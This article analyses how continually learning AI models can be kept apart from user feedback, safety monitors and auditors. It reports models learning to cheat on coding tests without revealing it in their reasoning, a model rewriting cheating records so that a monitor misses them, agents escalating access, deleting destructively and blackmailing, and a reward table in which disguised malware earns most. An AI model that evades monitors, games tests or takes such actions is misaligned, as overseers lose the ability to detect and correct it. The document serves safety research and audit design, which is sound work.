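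A narrower gate lets through only a description of what went wrong. Anthropic used something close to this for Claude Mythos Preview after the model behaved badly in early internal use. Engineers wrote new training tasks that penalised the model for faults such as escalating its own access and deleting things destructively, but they didn't try to recreate the situations in which staff had seen the problems. They also gave no reward for finishing the task, since that might have taught the model to do the same things more covertly.

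With this kind of gate, users' words and ratings don't have to enter the training data, and an attacker would have to mislead an engineer to influence the weights. But the gate is slow and, like written notes, can't convey many small preferences, so it suits safety repairs much better than everyday product tuning.

### Why training against a monitor can teach hiding

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For example, a coding model may write that it plans to fake a test result before it does so.

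Suppose training penalises the model whenever a monitor finds a written plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing the plan down. If cheating also raises its score on the task, training rewards the second option more.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an online essay from April 2026, describes an OpenAI experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks and penalised signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

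Anthropic measured how much a monitor's feedback helps a model evade it. Its researchers had Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheating that their training monitor reliably caught, so that they looked less suspicious. After one attempt, detection rates fell by 1 to 60 per cent, but every kind of cheating still appeared often enough to count as a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent of the kinds of cheating dropped below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train its models against this monitor. The test would become more realistic if the monitor's verdicts ever affected the reward.

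### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) updated the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model and its tests, to say that the company had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Several later models did not meet that standard.

Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a training task). The affected tasks involved graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasoned.

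Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for again training against the chain of thought by accident. Redwood, an AI safety research group, counted at least two independent errors, including an earlier, smaller one that affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6. It argued that similar mistakes with more powerful models could be catastrophic, and that nobody can trust a safety assessment if the developer can't ensure that training follows the plan. Redwood also praised Anthropic for disclosing the errors, and noted that its risk report did not rely much on monitoring the chain of thought.

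Redwood estimated that a few hours' work would have exposed the larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98 per cent chance of including at least one affected episode. The same sample would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the smaller error. For rare errors, Redwood suggests using software to change only the reasoning in many episodes and check whether the reward changes.

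Commenters on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* disagreed about whether the exposure mattered. One argued that a grader checking whether an office task is complete has no reason to base its score on the model's reasoning. Another replied that a grader would naturally give a lower score if the model stated an intention to cheat.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report supports the second view for at least one model. thezvi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company now believes the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing.

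The August report also revised the share of episodes to 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview and 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic had earlier given 7.8 per cent for Opus 4.7. The new figures count only exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may explain why they are lower. The report also gave a figure of 2.7 per cent for the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing that almost all of them were fixed.

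According to a news item on Webull, a brokerage site, the 2.7 per cent is a lower bound, and new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1 per cent. An auditor would need a clean random sample of about 3,000 episodes to be 95 per cent confident that the company had met this target.

Redwood's post on Anthropic congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built software to detect when reasoning had entered training, scanned its earlier runs, and found that it had made the same mistake as Anthropic.

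Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. In GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, graders that could see the reasoning scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. As a further check, it reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

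Redwood mostly agreed that the damage was probably small, and estimated that the tests removed about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern is about rare events. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only 15 attempts in every million, too few to show up in either of OpenAI's tests. Training might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, and the developer would lose an important warning. Redwood put the chance that the models had learned to suppress something like this at roughly 3 per cent.

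In response to Redwood's draft review, OpenAI updated its post to answer the most important questions. Redwood still thought the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

All of these models were discrete releases, so their developers could investigate past training runs while the weights stayed fixed. If a product like Composer had such an error for a month, the error could affect about 146 checkpoints, and each checkpoint would influence the user reactions used to train the next one.

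### The case for training on some oversight signals

A strict oversight firewall stops developers from training on some of their best evidence of misbehaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that they should train on some of it. Its author points out that most alignment training already rewards a substitute for good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion that an answer is honest and harmless, and thinks this has worked fairly well so far. The essay also quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but forbid training on its internal workings, and who thinks the answer depends on experiments that nobody has done yet.

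Steven Byrnes, whose views the essay discusses, expects that the reward driving open-ended continual learning will gradually dilute the good character a model acquired earlier. The essay responds that developers could continue alignment training as the model learns. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because today's methods depend on models having learned from human writing, in which people who promise to be honest usually are.

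If the essay's argument is right, a firewall that kept every safety signal out of training would be harmful. Only user approval would change the weights, and developers could use safety tests to reject a bad checkpoint but not to help train a better one.

As a compromise, developers can train on some signals and reserve others for checking. Anthropic says it does this. When its monitoring or audits find a problem, staff build a small fixed test that recreates it and use that test to develop a fix. They take the training data from a separate source and don't use the original monitors or audits in the process. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitoring and audit results still influence training indirectly.

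This approach requires careful investigation, which takes time. Anthropic needed several months to fix one cluster of behaviours, in which a model working as an agent resorted to blackmail. Composer could go through more than 400 checkpoints in three months. A developer that updates its model this often would probably have to pause learning from the affected kind of request until it understood the problem.

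### How user feedback can carry a monitor's verdict

Live feedback can breach the oversight firewall even if nobody connects a monitor to the reward. Suppose a monitor blocks a harmful answer. The user gets nothing useful and gives a bad rating, so the reward falls. Training then moves the weights away from answers the monitor catches. This is a deduction from how such training works, and researchers have not observed it in a deployed product.

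A coding model might receive a reward of 1 when a user gets the requested code, −1 when the monitor blocks it, and −0.5 when the model politely refuses. If the user asks for malware, the model can write it openly, disguise it as ordinary code, or refuse.

| Answer | Chance that the monitor blocks it | Average reward | Average reward if the developer discards blocked conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
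| Open malware | 90% | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Disguised malware | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | 0% | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The monitor makes open malware less rewarding than a refusal, but disguised malware earns more than either. Discarding the blocked conversations removes the penalty for being caught, so even open malware then earns more than a refusal. Cursor's discarded tool calls created a similar loophole.

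A safer rule would exclude conversations based only on the user's request, before the model answers. If software removed every apparent request for malware, neither kind of malware would earn a reward. The developer would then need separate safety training for those requests, and the rule would miss disguised ones.

The monitor could also alert staff without blocking the answer. The user's rating would then contain no information about the monitor, but the user would receive the malware.

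### Leakage through release gates

A release gate, such as the internal tests that Cursor runs on each Composer checkpoint, can also pass information from oversight to training. Each pass-or-fail decision reveals at most one bit about the test, so a product with 1,752 candidates a year could leak up to 1,752 bits. Predictable decisions reveal less. If 95 per cent of candidates pass, each decision reveals about 0.29 bits on average, or roughly 500 bits a year.

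Leakage matters because it makes test scores less reliable. As with medical devices whose makers learn only whether each update passed, k decisions can steer the developer to at most 2ᵏ different models, provided nothing else about the test has leaked. To cover all of them, the Hoeffding margin used for certified regions, with N test cases and an accepted chance of error β, rises to

√((k ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N).

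With 10,000 cases and 99 per cent confidence, the margin grows as follows:

| Earlier decisions made with the same test | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 6.1 points |
| 1,752 | 24.7 points |

These are worst-case figures. A developer that only discards failed candidates will use little of the available information, while one that adjusts its training after each failure may use much more. If the developer knows in advance that at most 20 of the 1,752 candidates will fail, far fewer sequences of results are possible and the final margin is about 7.5 points.

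Exact scores reveal more than pass-or-fail results. Suppose 100 candidates each refuse 98 per cent of malicious requests, and the developer tests each on 2,000 prompts. The best will typically score about 98.8 per cent by luck. If the developer releases that candidate and publishes its score, the score will be inflated even though nobody trained on the test.

### Reusable and rotating tests

Dwork and co-authors introduced a partial remedy, the reusable holdout, in 2015. The developer has a practice test, and an independent party keeps a hidden one. For each candidate, software compares the two scores, adding random noise to the comparison. If the scores differ by no more than a set threshold, it returns only the practice score, which reveals very little about the hidden cases. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the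 budget runs out, the hidden test has to be replaced.

For example, suppose the threshold is 1 point. If a candidate refuses 97.0 per cent of malicious requests in the practice test and 96.6 per cent in the hidden one, the developer is told only the practice score of 97.0. If a later candidate scores 99 and 95 per cent, the developer learns that the hidden score is about 95 and that the model fits the practice test too closely. The developer can test a very large number of candidates this way, as long as few of them reveal such a gap. But the method's guarantee, like the one for a certified region, holds only if all the cases come from one unchanging population.

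Developers can also rotate their tests. With a new set of 10,000 cases each week, the developer of a product like Composer would make at most 34 decisions with any one set. This would keep the worst-case margin below 4 points but require 520,000 cases a year.

Some new test cases can come from incidents. After Claude models misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that serious. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. A firewall should let information about incidents pass from live use to oversight, because otherwise the tests would cover only problems that someone had anticipated.

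New questions don't help if the same flawed judge marks them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system whose written instructions changed in response to a judge's scores. One change raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects. Wahi recommends a final test that plays no part in development, and distinguishes between independent questions and independent judges. An auditor would ideally have both.

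Wahi also describes a trap for leaked answers. The tester adds a question whose official answer is deliberately wrong, so a model reasoning normally should not give it. A model that gives it may have had access to the answer key. This is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating, since the model could have given the wrong answer by chance.

### What auditors and developers can share

An audit firewall can't block all contact, because auditors need confidential information to do their work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The firewall has to let such information reach the auditor while preventing the developer from controlling the conclusions.

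Current arrangements don't fully achieve this. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. The stated reason was that METR had received sensitive information. A company with this power could also remove an embarrassing finding, and readers couldn't tell.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to the company, that people wait before moving between industry and audit roles, and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Under their proposal, the auditor would choose the tests, and the company could correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Boards, and sometimes regulators, could receive a full report while the public got a redacted one.

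Published findings can also undermine later audits. If an auditor publishes the prompts that made a model misbehave, the developer may collect them from the internet as training data. A model that learns from its users could receive the prompts sooner, because readers will try them on it. The model might then learn to handle those exact prompts while still failing on similar ones.

Anthropic tries to keep public test sets out of its training data by filtering out those that carry a canary string, a distinctive piece of text marking a document as unsuitable for training. A user who copies a single prompt into a chat will usually leave the string out, so the filter can miss it. Other safeguards can fail too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the August risk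 report. The review noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data and that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called the criticism fair.

An auditor can reduce the problem by publishing results immediately and prompts only after retiring them. The new tests must differ substantially from the old ones, or training on the retired prompts will still inflate the scores.

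Update logs create a different conflict, between auditing and privacy. A published log can contain hashes in place of users' data, but an auditor who wants to rerun an update needs the original data, which for a coding assistant might include a customer's unreleased software. An auditor would also check users' conversations for signs that the model treats vulnerable users differently, so withholding all of them would weaken the audit.

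Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise it. Attested hardware could go further by running the auditor's program on the conversations and releasing only the result. The auditor would still have to make sure the result contained no quotes from the conversations.

A log also covers only the processes its designers remembered to include. On Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback, a setting meant for internal use turned off the filters against biological weapons and the associated logging. The Next Web reports that this lasted eleven months and affected about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. After discovering the gap, the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in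 February from very low to low.

### How each response fits the firewalls

None of the five responses satisfies all three firewalls without further rules.

| Response | Use firewall | Oversight firewall | Audit firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights | Strong between releases, since users cannot change the served weights; feedback may still shape the next release | Good if the developer submits few candidates, because each test then reveals little | Good, because the auditor can examine one fixed model without seeing users' conversations |
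| Disclose and audit again | Weak, because learning continues between audits | Weak if published prompts enter the training data | Mixed, because the auditor often relies on the developer to report changes |
| Log every update | Weak, because a log records the flow of user data without stopping it | Useful for finding breaches, if the log shows everything that the graders saw | Strained, because checking an update can expose users' data |
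| Approve changes in advance | Partial, because the plan can limit which data and rewards may affect the weights | At risk, because every update has to pass a test | Good if an outside party holds the tests and the developer learns only the result |
| Certified region | Weak against the flow of data, but strong against its effects on the certified requirement | Good for that requirement, because updates inside the region need no new test | Good if the auditor checks the region with private cases |

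Freezing the weights comes closest to meeting all three, but in Wahi's example a judge's preferences entered the system through its written instructions. A strict freeze would therefore also have to forbid software from revising instructions or memory in response to a monitor's verdicts.

A certified region largely avoids the leakage that repeated testing causes, because the auditor checks the region only once. But the model could still learn to hide misbehaviour that the certificate doesn't cover, and the method doesn't yet work for a whole large language model.

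For products that have to keep learning, advance approval is the most adaptable choice, because a regulator can write the firewalls into the plan. The plan for a coding model could exclude dangerous requests from live training, hide the chain of thought from graders, and require an outside party to rotate the release tests. An update log would let an auditor check whether the developer had followed those rules. Each rule would need its own test, because Anthropic and OpenAI both intended to keep reasoning away from their graders and failed.
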